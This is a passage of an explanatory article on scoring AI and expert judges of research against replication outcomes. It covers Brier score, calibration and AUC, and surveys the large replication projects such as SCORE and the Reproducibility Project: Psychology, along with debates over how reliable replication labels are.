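# Using Replication Results to Test Whether AI Judges Research Better Than Experts

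## Why use replications to test a judge of research?

Journals and conferences use peer review to decide which research to publish. An editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists in its subject, who look for errors, criticise the methods and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. AI systems now do some of this work. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

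It is hard to tell whether AI systems judge research well, and harder to tell whether they judge it better than specialists, because the specialists' own opinions are usually the standard for a correct answer. A replication tests a published claim again with new data, so its result does not depend on what any reviewer thought of the paper. Replications can therefore test any judge of research, meaning any person, group, market or AI system that rates how likely a claim is to hold up.

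### The limit of grading by agreement

Developers commonly validate an AI judge by checking that it reaches the same verdicts as people. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts label a set of responses, and the developers then compare the AI judge's labels with the experts' labels. They measure agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the judge's positive labels that the experts also gave and the share of the experts' positive labels that the judge also gave. A judge passes if its F1 is above 0.70. This is a sensible test for developers who want more of the judgement that experts already provide, but it cannot show whether a judge is better than the experts.

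Suppose that experts reach the right verdict, sound or unsound, on 70 of 100 claims, and a machine is scored by how often it agrees with them. A machine that copies the experts gets a perfect score, while one that is right about all 100 claims scores only 70, because the 30 cases in which it corrects the experts count as errors. A middling score is hardly more informative. A machine that agrees with the experts on 66 claims could be right about as few as 36 or as many as 96, depending on how many of their mistakes it shares.

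Expert verdicts are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A machine could therefore match one committee's decisions perfectly and still score poorly against the other's.

Their own study went below the level of verdicts. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms, taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, for correctness, significance and evidence. About a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers raised had no counterpart in any human review, and a comparison of verdicts would have given no credit for them. This design loosens the limit, since a scientist can often recognise a good criticism that he or she would never have thought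 of. It does not remove it. Where the AI reviewer is right and the scientist cannot see why, the criticism still goes down as incorrect. (Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have a related worry about automating research on AI safety, much of which they think humans judge badly.)

The solution is to score the judge against ground truth, meaning outcomes obtained independently of the judge's opinion. Experts and AI systems rate the same claims and are scored against the same outcomes. The experts' accuracy becomes the expert baseline, which another judge can exceed. Disagreeing with the experts then lowers an AI system's score only when the experts are right, and raises it when they are wrong.

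An AI judge can agree with experts to some extent and still fail to predict which claims will replicate. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was a US programme that collected replications along with human and machine predictions of their results. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built to predict experts' ratings of claims. The systems matched the spread of human ratings modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The experts' ratings may have held little information about replication, or the systems may have copied them too crudely to pick it up. Comparing the systems with the ratings alone would not have revealed this failure.

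### What a replication tests

Researchers have used "replication" and "reproduction" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) notes that some of the center's own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. It adopts three definitions. To see how they differ, suppose a team tutors 100 pupils, doesn't tutor 100 others, and finds that the tutored pupils get higher exam marks.

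- A reproduction asks the same question with the same data and the same analysis. Another analyst takes the team's file of marks, repeats the calculation and sees whether the reported numbers come out.
- A robustness check keeps the data but changes the analysis in ways that a reasonable analyst could defend, for instance by adjusting for the pupils' earlier grades.
- A replication asks the same question with independent data. Someone tutors new pupils, or finds existing school records that the original team did not use.

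If the tutored group happened to contain brighter pupils, the difference in marks will still reproduce perfectly and may survive several robustness checks. Only testing new pupils is likely to reveal the problem. The Center for Open Science reports that the three kinds of check were only modestly correlated in the SCORE results. Passing one is therefore weak evidence of passing another.

Researchers mostly use a p-value to judge whether a replication succeeded. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress these other assumptions because a small p-value can also come from breaking one of them, for example when a team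 runs many analyses and reports the best one. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less is called "statistically significant". People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or as the probability that chance alone produced the data.

The p-value also does not measure how big an effect is. The effect size does, and it can be a difference in exam marks, say, or a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and whose square gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. Effects of very different sizes can have similar p-values. If a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses, the p-value against a fair coin is about 0.035. If another lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000, the p-value is about 0.047. The first coin's share of heads is eleven percentage points above 50%, while the second's is only one point above. Wasserstein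 and Lazar make the same point in the American Statistical Association's statement of principles, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*: any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, a hundred tosses have only about a 13% chance of showing a significant excess of heads, while a thousand tosses have about an 88% chance. So a small replication will usually miss a real but modest effect.

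A replication has less power than planned if the true effect is smaller than the replicators assumed. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, distinguish planned power, which assumes an effect size chosen in advance, from actual power, which depends on the true effect. Replicators often plan around the effect reported in the original study, which tends to be too large because chance overestimates are more likely to reach statistical significance. Across the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the main SCORE replication paper, median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. But the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies, so the power to detect the true effects must often have been lower.

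That paper's most widely applicable measure of replication success, and the usual one elsewhere, is a statistically significant effect in the original direction. About half of the claims met this criterion, which is hard for borderline findings to meet. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of meeting it in a replication of the same size. They add that this does not mean that three-quarters of such findings are false.

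### How to score a judge

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the judge's yes-or-no verdict matches the outcome. If a judge gives probabilities, anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the judge was, so a judge that gives a claim a 0.55 chance of replicating gets the same score as one that gives it 0.95, whether or not the claim replicates.

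The Brier score keeps the probability. For each claim, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if not), and square the difference; the score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A judge that answers 0.5 for every claim scores exactly 0.25. A judge cannot expect to improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. If a claim's true chance of replicating is q and the judge states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition in forecasting replication outcomes, ranks its entrants by this score.

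A score below 0.25 can still be unimpressive, because a judge could get one without reading any papers if it knew the base rate, the share of claims in a set that replicate. A judge that gave the base rate, b, as its forecast for every claim would score b(1 − b), which is 0.21 when the base rate is 0.3. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports an example using questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234 on recent questions, which is better than 0.25 but worse than the 0.216 scored by forecasting the base rate every time.

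A judge's Brier score improves with both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the judge's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 should replicate. Resolution is how far the judge's probabilities separate claims that replicate from claims that do not. A judge that gives every claim the base rate of replication has perfect calibration but no resolution, so it is no use for choosing between papers.

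A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, and which Prati and Johari (2026) restate in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, splits the score accordingly. Sort the claims into groups that share the same stated probability p. Let n be the number of claims in a group and f the share of them that replicated. Then

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

where

- uncertainty = b(1 − b), a property of the claims that no judge can change;
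- resolution = (1/N) Σ n(f − b)², summed over the groups;
- calibration error = (1/N) Σ n(p − f)², summed over the groups.

Statisticians usually call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. The uncertainty term equals the score of a forecast that always gives the base rate, so a judge beats that forecast only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" if it meets this condition.

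The remaining measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), measures only ranking. It is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen claim that replicated above a randomly chosen claim that did not, with half credit for a tie. Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave this interpretation in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* for medical ratings of diseased and healthy patients. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Because only the order counts, a judge can have an excellent AUC even if its probabilities are absurd. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that changing the forecasts without changing their order leaves the ROC curve the same.

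### Ten claims, worked through

Suppose that five of ten claims replicate. A judge gives five of the ten a 0.8 probability of replicating, and four of those replicate. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and one of those replicates.

If we count 0.8 as a yes and 0.2 as a no, the judge is right about eight of the ten claims, so its accuracy is 80%. Each of those eight adds a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, and each of the two misses adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16.

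The decomposition also gives 0.16. The base rate is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One group replicated at a rate of 0.8 and the other at 0.2, each 0.3 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Both rates equal the probabilities the judge stated, so calibration error is zero. The total is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

The AUC compares each of the five claims that replicated with each of the five that did not, which makes 25 pairs. The judge rated the replicated claim higher in 16 pairs (0.8 against 0.2), rated both claims the same in eight, and rated the replicated claim lower in one. A correct ordering counts as one point and a tie as half a point, so the AUC is 20 out of 25, or 0.80.

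Now keep the two groups as they are and change only the numbers that the judge attaches to them.

| Probabilities for the two groups | Accuracy | AUC | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 50% (half credit for 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

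The overconfident judge in the second row and the timid one in the third separate claims that replicate from claims that don't exactly as well as the judge in the first. All three therefore have the same accuracy and AUC, and only the Brier score penalises the second and third for their poor probabilities. That penalty matters a lot to someone deciding how much to risk on a single finding, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know which papers to check first.

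### Two kinds of known answer

All of these scores treat the replication outcome as correct, but a replication result is evidence about the original claim rather than proof. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the 13 methods that SCORE used to decide whether a replication had succeeded. At typical sample sizes, none could reliably do so from one original study and one replication. Some of the outcomes used to score judges will therefore be wrong, a problem known as label noise. Over many claims, a better judge should still score higher, provided that the errors do not systematically favour one side.

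Arithmetical errors, by contrast, give answers that are certain but narrow. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible, whatever reviewers think of the paper. A known error also lets a tester check whether the judge can correct it, as well as whether the judge notices it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes testing AI evaluators on material whose faults the tester already knows, alongside a verified control. In a small organic-chemistry demonstration, the AI system detected a fault involving units but then got the repaired calculation wrong. However, an impossible average in a minor table may not affect a paper's main finding, and a paper whose finding is a fluke can have correct arithmetic.

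## What outcomes have the large replication projects produced?

Most known replication outcomes come from large projects that retested batches of published claims under common rules. The rules matter because someone who replicates a single study has usually picked it for a reason, often because they doubt it. Projects also need to name the claims they tested so that others can score a judge on them. Two industrial laboratories had earlier reported that they could replicate only 11% and 25% of the landmark cell-biology findings they tried. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), calls these numbers stunning but hard to interpret, because the laboratories gave no details of the studies, methods or results.

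### Psychology and experimental economics

The Open Science Collaboration's Reproducibility Project: Psychology drew its claims from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Volunteers given a free choice might have picked papers they distrusted, so the coordinators released articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal, and matched them with teams that had relevant interests and skills. Of the 488 articles those journals published that year, 158 became available and teams took on 111. Most of the remaining articles needed unusual participants (such as macaques or people with autism), brain scanners or specialised knowledge. By default, a team replicated the last experiment in its article, because the first is often only a preliminary demonstration.

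The teams finished 100 replications in time. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one. The average correlation fell by about half, from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. The replications had an average power of about 92% to detect the original effects, so roughly nine in ten should have succeeded if those effects had been real and accurately measured.

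A year later, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, avoided the matching problem by replicating every study that met their criteria. These were the 18 laboratory experiments published in two top economics journals between 2011 and 2014 that compared separate groups of people. From each paper, they tested the significant finding that its authors had emphasised most, with at least 90% power to detect the original effect. Eleven of the 18 (61%) replicated, and the replication effects averaged 66% of the original size. Four of the seven failures had effects close to zero, and the other three came fairly close to replicating.

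The 18 economics studies are too few to show that economics is more reliable than psychology. The 95% confidence interval for the replication rate runs from about 39% to 80% in economics and from about 27% to 46% in psychology. Camerer and colleagues thought it premature to draw strong conclusions about the two fields. They noted, for instance, that the psychology project had included more complicated effects, in which one factor changes the influence of another, and that these had replicated less often.

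### Many Labs and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments

The Many Labs projects instead tested a few psychological effects in many places at once. In the first, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects on 36 samples of participants, more than 6,000 people in all, and ten replicated consistently. The organisers had picked effects that could be tested quickly and easily on a computer, and several were already famous, so the high success rate is weak evidence about psychology as a whole. Many Labs 2 (2018) tested 28 effects on about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories, and 15 effects replicated. Later projects in the series addressed narrower questions, such as whether the quality of student participants changes over a semester and whether reviewing a replication's design in advance makes success more likely.

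The Many Labs projects provide few results for testing a judge, but those results are unusually dependable. A replication with thousands of participants is unlikely to miss an effect of any practical size, although it can still differ from the original study in an important way.

In 2018, many of the economists behind the 2016 project published replications of 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. Because the original effects were likely to be exaggerated, the team first collected enough data in each replication to have 90% power to detect an effect three-quarters as large as the original. If the finding did not replicate, they collected enough additional data to have 90% power to detect an effect half as large. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated (62%), and the effects across all 21 replications averaged about half the original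 size.

### Biomedicine

Laboratory biology has produced fewer replication results, largely because its experiments are hard to repeat. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to replicate 193 experiments from 53 high-profile papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 of them (Errington et al., 2021). The papers described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors, and some did not help. An effect counted as replicated if it met at least three of five criteria. By that standard, 40% of the positive effects replicated, as did 80% of the effects originally reported as null. The median replication effect was 85% smaller than the original.

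The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative sampled Brazil's biomedical research rather than its most celebrated papers. Fifty-six laboratories repeated published experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. The laboratories obtained valid replications of 47 experiments, of which between 15% and 45% succeeded, depending on the criterion.

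A paper in either project can include several experiments, and each experiment can involve several effects. This makes it harder to identify the paper's "claim", and to ask a judge for one probability that it will replicate, than with a psychology paper that has one main test.

### SCORE

SCORE is the largest source of replication outcomes and the only one of these projects built to test judges. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it to develop and evaluate automated measures of confidence in research claims, and the replications supplied the test data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. Tyner and colleagues report the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

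The researchers randomly sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology journals, stratifying the sample by journal and year. Every paper had to contain a positive result, backed by a statistical test on data about people or human organisations. They made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication, choosing 600 at random in the first phase and adding the other 900 in a second phase without further random selection. The first 600 supplied about nine-tenths of the claims that teams eventually tested. The researchers selected one claim to test from each of 1,300 eligible papers and several from each of the other 200.

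The next step was not random, because each paper needed a volunteer who had the right expertise and could do the work with the time and money available. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, about 11% of those eligible.

This changed the mix of subjects. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones, while political science fell from 14% to 9% and education from 11% to 8%. Completion rates also varied by field, with teams finishing 58 of the 65 psychology papers they started but only 18 of 28 in sociology. Within each field, studies that were cheap to repeat presumably had a better chance of completion than those that needed years of fieldwork. It is unclear whether this selection raised or lowered the success rate. Tyner and colleagues remark that it is easy to invent reasons why expensive research would replicate more often, less often or equally often.

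Each team wrote a plan for what the project called a good-faith test of the claim, using the original materials where it could get them. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one was willing, criticised the plan, and the team registered the final version before starting. A good-faith test could differ from the original study. If an American study from 2009 used Barack Obama as an example of a president, a team working a decade later had to decide whether the claim was about Obama, the sitting president or national leaders in general.

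The teams collected new data for 128 of the 274 claims. For the other 146, they relied on existing data that the original study had not used, such as another survey. The success rate was 54.7% with new data and 55.5% with existing data.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, 98 showed no significant effect, and 24 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Counted by paper, the success rate was 49.3%, or 80.8 out of 164. Each paper has a weight of one, split equally among its claims, so a paper with two successes out of three counts as two-thirds of a success. The rate is lower by paper because papers with many tested claims tended to do better than papers with one. Counting by claim treats a paper's claims as independent, while counting by paper treats them as if they all succeed or fail together. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Both figures use the usual criterion.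 Across 13 criteria, the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variation explained fell from about 6% to 1%. Most of the replications were larger than the original studies, with a median sample of 545 compared with 206. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when teams collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing data, where the original effects were already small.

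Differences between fields were modest and could easily have arisen by chance. The success rate by paper ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, and the education figure rests on only 13 papers. Economics was slightly below psychology (49.0%), the reverse of what the 2015 and 2016 projects found, though SCORE's economics papers included finance and went well beyond laboratory experiments.

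SCORE also checked papers from the same pool for data availability, reproducibility and robustness. The Center for Open Science reports that the original data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Analysts tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, and got precisely the reported result for 54% and at least approximately that result for 74%. For another set of 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed each paper's data in their own way, and 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion. Researchers could also use these outcomes to test a judge on reproducibility and robustness, though not on replication.

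### Health behaviour

The newest project is the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, which covers studies published between 2015 and 2024. The organisers set the claim in advance and replicators may not change it, according to the Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project* page. Teams aim for 90% power to detect the original effect. The current round uses only existing data, such as long-running surveys and public health databases, and pays $750 per replication, so it again favours claims that are cheap to test.

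The deadline for replications was 1 December 2026, and all outcomes were due to become public that month. Until then, teams had to keep their results private, which makes the claims useful for testing forecasts. The Predicting Replicability Challenge has already used an interim batch for this. Of its 41 completed claims, 46% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science.

| Project | Where the claims came from | Number replicated | Share that succeeded |
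|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology (2015) | Three psychology journals, 2008 | 100 studies | 36% |
| Experimental economics (2016) | Two economics journals, 2011–2014 | 18 studies | 61% |
| Many Labs 1 (2014) | Effects picked by the organisers | 13 effects | 77% |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | Effects picked by the organisers | 28 effects | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments (2018) | Social science papers, 2010–2015 | 21 studies | 62% |
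| Cancer biology (2021) | High-profile cancer papers | 50 experiments | 40% of positive effects (three of five criteria) |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) | Brazilian biomedical papers | 47 experiments | 15–45%, by criterion |
| SCORE (2026) | 62 social and behavioural science journals, 2009–2018 | 274 claims | 55% of claims, 49% of papers |
| Health Behavior (interim, 2026) | Health behaviour papers, 2015–2024 | 41 claims | 46% |

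Replication rates vary considerably between projects, and nobody has found a simple reason. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects, including many smaller ones. It found no overall improvement in rates over time and no robust link between a project's rate and its field or the standing of the journals it sampled. Differences in how projects chose their claims may explain some of the variation.

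### The FORRT database

Researchers also publish replications one at a time, outside the large projects, and these are easy to miss. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a community of researchers, collects both kinds. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* traces the collection to 2021, when volunteers led by Helena Hartmann began listing replications, mainly of seminal findings. Others then turned the list into a database.

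*The Replication Database* (Röseler and colleagues, 2024) describes a database that at the time held 1,239 original findings paired with replications. According to a summary of the paper, *replication database*, the entries came from large projects, public lists and individual studies, and most were from psychology journals. The database includes statistical results, such as effect sizes, that a model can learn from. By 2025 it held more than 3,000 replication effects, and the Center for Open Science gave training data from it to competitors in its forecasting challenge.

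FORRT now also runs a broader library that omits the statistics so that it can grow faster and cover any field. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the library contains more than 4,700 original findings, including some that analysts have tried to reproduce but not to replicate.

The FORRT library is many times larger than SCORE, but it is better suited to training a judge than to testing one. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* describes the library's coverage as neither representative nor comprehensive, and warns readers not to treat its success rate as an estimate for research in general. The library includes a study only if it was presented as a replication before its results were reported, and volunteers have searched some fields more thoroughly than others. The replications range from close copies to tests of the same hypothesis by different methods.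 FORRT labels each as successful, failed or mixed according to how the replicators described the result. A model trained on these labels therefore learns a looser definition of success than the one used to score it on SCORE. The difference may be small in practice, because SCORE's researchers almost always followed statistical significance when they gave their own opinion on whether a claim had replicated.

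### The stock as a test set

Excluding biomedicine and the FORRT database, the projects in the table provide roughly 500 claims with known outcomes. About half come from psychology and a tenth from economics. Most of the rest come from business, politics, sociology, education and health.

Five hundred claims are enough to tell a good judge from a poor one, but not to rank two judges of similar accuracy. Suppose a judge is right about 70% of claims in the long run. On 41 claims, its measured accuracy could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. On SCORE's 274 claims, the margin would be about five points if every claim were independent, and about seven if claims from the same paper always replicated or failed together. A three-point lead over an expert baseline on SCORE alone would therefore be weak evidence that an AI system is the better judge.

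The base rate also differs from project to project. A judge that always predicted failure would be correct on 64% of the claims in the 2015 psychology project but only 39% of those in the economics project, so accuracy figures from different projects are not directly comparable. In a test that pools projects, a judge could score somewhat higher just by recognising which project a claim came from.

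Finally, almost every claim in the set is a published positive result. SCORE admitted only such claims, though about 90% of all claims in a sample of 200 of its papers were significant anyway. The set can therefore be used to test whether a judge spots effects that will not replicate, but rarely whether it spots studies that wrongly reported no effect. SCORE also excluded qualitative research, and none of the projects included manuscripts that journals had rejected. Peer reviewers assess those manuscripts too, so a test on published claims covers only part of their work and omits the weakest submissions.

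## How far can a replication result be trusted as the right answer?

A successful replication makes a claim more likely to be true and a failed one makes it less likely, but neither is conclusive. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the 2015 psychology project in which the median hypothesis had a 56% chance of being true before replication. A success raised this to 98%, and a failure lowered it to 6%.

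The 6% depends heavily on the replication's power. Suppose a true claim has a 60% chance of replicating and a false one has a 2.5% chance, which is half of the conventional 5% because the effect must also be in the original direction. Starting again from a 56% probability that the claim is true, a success still raises it to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%. Low power therefore makes "failed" an untrustworthy label, while leaving "replicated" fairly trustworthy.

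### Thirteen definitions of success

SCORE's success rate varied widely across its 13 criteria. Some of this variation arose because most criteria could not be applied to every paper, but much of it came from differences between the criteria themselves.

- **Significance in the original direction:** this is the usual criterion, and 49.3% of papers met it.
- **Original effect inside the replication's confidence interval:** the 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that the replication data do not reject at the 5% level. The replication succeeds if this range includes the effect that the original study reported (28.6%).
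- **Meta-analysis:** the replicators pool the two studies, giving more weight to the more precise one. The replication succeeds if the pooled effect is significant in the original direction (74.8%).
- **Small telescopes:** the replicators work out how small an effect would have left the original study with only 33% power. The replication fails only if it shows that the true effect is smaller than that (about 69% succeeded). Uri Simonsohn introduced this criterion in *Small telescopes* (2015) to separate replications that contradict a finding from those that are merely too noisy to confirm it.

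Suppose the tutoring study described earlier found a difference of 6 marks, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.5. One team repeats it with ten times as many pupils and finds a difference of 2 marks, with a standard error of 0.8. Another team repeats it at the original size and finds 3 marks, with a standard error of 2.5.

| Criterion | Large replication: 2 marks (interval 0.4 to 3.6) | Small replication: 3 marks (interval −1.9 to 7.9) |
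|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | Pass (p = 0.01) | Fail (p = 0.23) |
| Original 6 marks inside the interval | Fail | Pass |
| Meta-analysis | Pass (pooled effect 2.4) | Pass (pooled effect 4.5) |
| Small telescopes (threshold 3.8 marks) | Fail | Pass |

The large replication is good evidence that tutoring helps a little and that the original study greatly exaggerated the benefit. It is a success if the claim was that tutoring helps, but not if the claim was that it adds about six marks. The small replication provides little evidence either way, yet it passes three of the four criteria because it is too imprecise to contradict anything.

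Simonsohn (2016) points out in *Evaluating Replications* that a large enough replication will exclude the original effect from its interval whenever the original was exaggerated, even if the effect is real. The reverse criterion, which requires the replication's effect to fall inside the original's interval, is too lenient. A false finding with a p-value of 0.049 has an interval that barely excludes zero, so about half of its replications would fall inside it. Meta-analysis is also lenient, because every original result in SCORE was positive.

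*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a median correlation of 0.51 between pairs of criteria for replication success, with correlations ranging from 0.20 to 0.98. If two criteria each passed half of the papers, a correlation of 0.51 would mean they agreed on about three-quarters of the papers. A judge that predicted one criterion perfectly would then be about 75% accurate when scored on the other.

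The psychologist Daniel Lakens thinks most of these criteria are irrelevant. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that if researchers based a claim on a significant test result, the replication should be judged by the same test. If the claim included the size of the effect, the replicators should compare sizes as well. This is sensible advice for testing a judge too, since the judge needs to know in advance what it is predicting. Significance is also practical to use because it was the only one of the 13 criteria that applied to every SCORE paper.

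Its main drawback is that it records inconclusive replications as failures. Simonsohn estimates that about 40 of the 100 replications in the 2015 psychology project succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were inconclusive. A tester could leave out the inconclusive ones, but that would make the test smaller.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some labels will be wrong by chance. Replications with 90% power miss, on average, one true effect in ten, however carefully teams carry them out.

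Exaggerated original effects make this much worse. If a team plans for 90% power to detect the reported effect, the actual power is about 58% when the true effect is two-thirds as large and about 37% when it is half as large. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore recommend 90% power to detect half to two-thirds of the original effect. For a finding that was only just significant, this takes a sample six to ten times the original size. They think inadequate power contributed to the psychology project's 36% success rate. SCORE did better, with median power to detect three-quarters of the original effect of 94.5% for papers replicated with new data and 83.7% for those replicated with existing data.

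Changes of population or materials are harder to assess because every replication involves some. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) discusses an example. In a 1983 study, American students called on a sunny day reported being more satisfied with their lives than those called on a rainy day, unless the caller had drawn attention to the weather. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations showed essentially no effect. But the Australians answered on ordinary days throughout the year, after many other questions, and were a more varied group than the students.

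Simonsohn doubts that any of this explains the failure. Low satisfaction on rainy days had driven the original effect, and those days came well into a rainy spell, so they were not unusual compared with the days before. The students had also made plenty of other judgements before the phone rang, and satisfaction varied slightly less among the Australians than among the students. The original effect was also suspiciously large. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 between the recently married and the recently widowed. Few replications are scrutinised as closely as this one.

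Replicators also make mistakes, such as administering a task incorrectly or choosing the wrong variable from an existing survey. SCORE's advance peer review presumably caught some of these, but nobody knows how many remain.

SCORE's results suggest that chance alone doesn't explain why some replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If an effect is zero, this should happen about 2.5% of the time. Even if all 274 claims had been false, chance would have produced about seven such results, and SCORE found 24. Some of those effects may run the other way in a new population, while others may reflect confounding or mistakes. Any of these causes could also make a false claim appear to replicate, so false claims may replicate more than 2.5% of the time.

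### The 2016 dispute over the psychology project

Psychologists debated in *Science* how much such problems had distorted the 2015 results. In *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that the data were consistent with high replicability. They listed replications that differed greatly from the original studies. For example, one study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

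To estimate how often true effects would fail to replicate under such conditions, they used data from the first Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories ran the same studies. They treated each laboratory's result as an "original" and found that the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval only 65.5% of the time. At that rate, about 34 of the 100 psychology replications would have failed even if every original finding had been true.

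They also found that replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, but only 15.4% when they had not. They took this as strong evidence that departures from the original methods had biased the project's results towards failed replications.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) defended the psychology project in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. In Many Labs, when one laboratory's result fell outside another's confidence interval, it was about equally likely to be above or below it. In the psychology project, 83% of the replications had smaller effects than the original. Random differences between laboratories would not produce such a one-sided pattern, but exaggerated original effects would.

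Gilbert and colleagues criticised changes made in six replications, but the original authors had recommended or accepted three of those changes, and a fourth study had replicated successfully. Authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a replication of it. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original had almost no correlation with success (0.015).

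Anderson and colleagues proposed revising the unendorsed plans and trying again. Many Labs 5 later did this for ten of the studies, and the revised plans produced effects about as small as the old ones had. This is fairly strong evidence that poor fidelity did not explain most of the failures, at least for those ten studies.

Gilbert and colleagues had a stronger case that a single replication is weak evidence. When Many Labs pooled the results from all its laboratories, 85% of the findings replicated, but only 34% of the individual laboratories' results fell inside the original study's confidence interval. However, both sides had relied on interval measures of this kind, which Lakens (2016) considered "basically impossible to interpret". Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data did not yet warrant either optimism or pessimism. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*,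 Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the conclusion that pessimism was not yet warranted.

### The case against average replication rates

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to replication rates on mathematical grounds. No replication copies the original exactly, so each has its own probability of success, φ, which depends on its participants, materials and setting. Let μ be the average of these probabilities, and let ρ measure how much they vary, from 0 (not at all) to 1:

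ρ = Var(φ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

They first suppose that all m replications in a project share a single φ, drawn at random. The variance of the observed success rate, as an estimate of μ, is then

μ(1 − μ) [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

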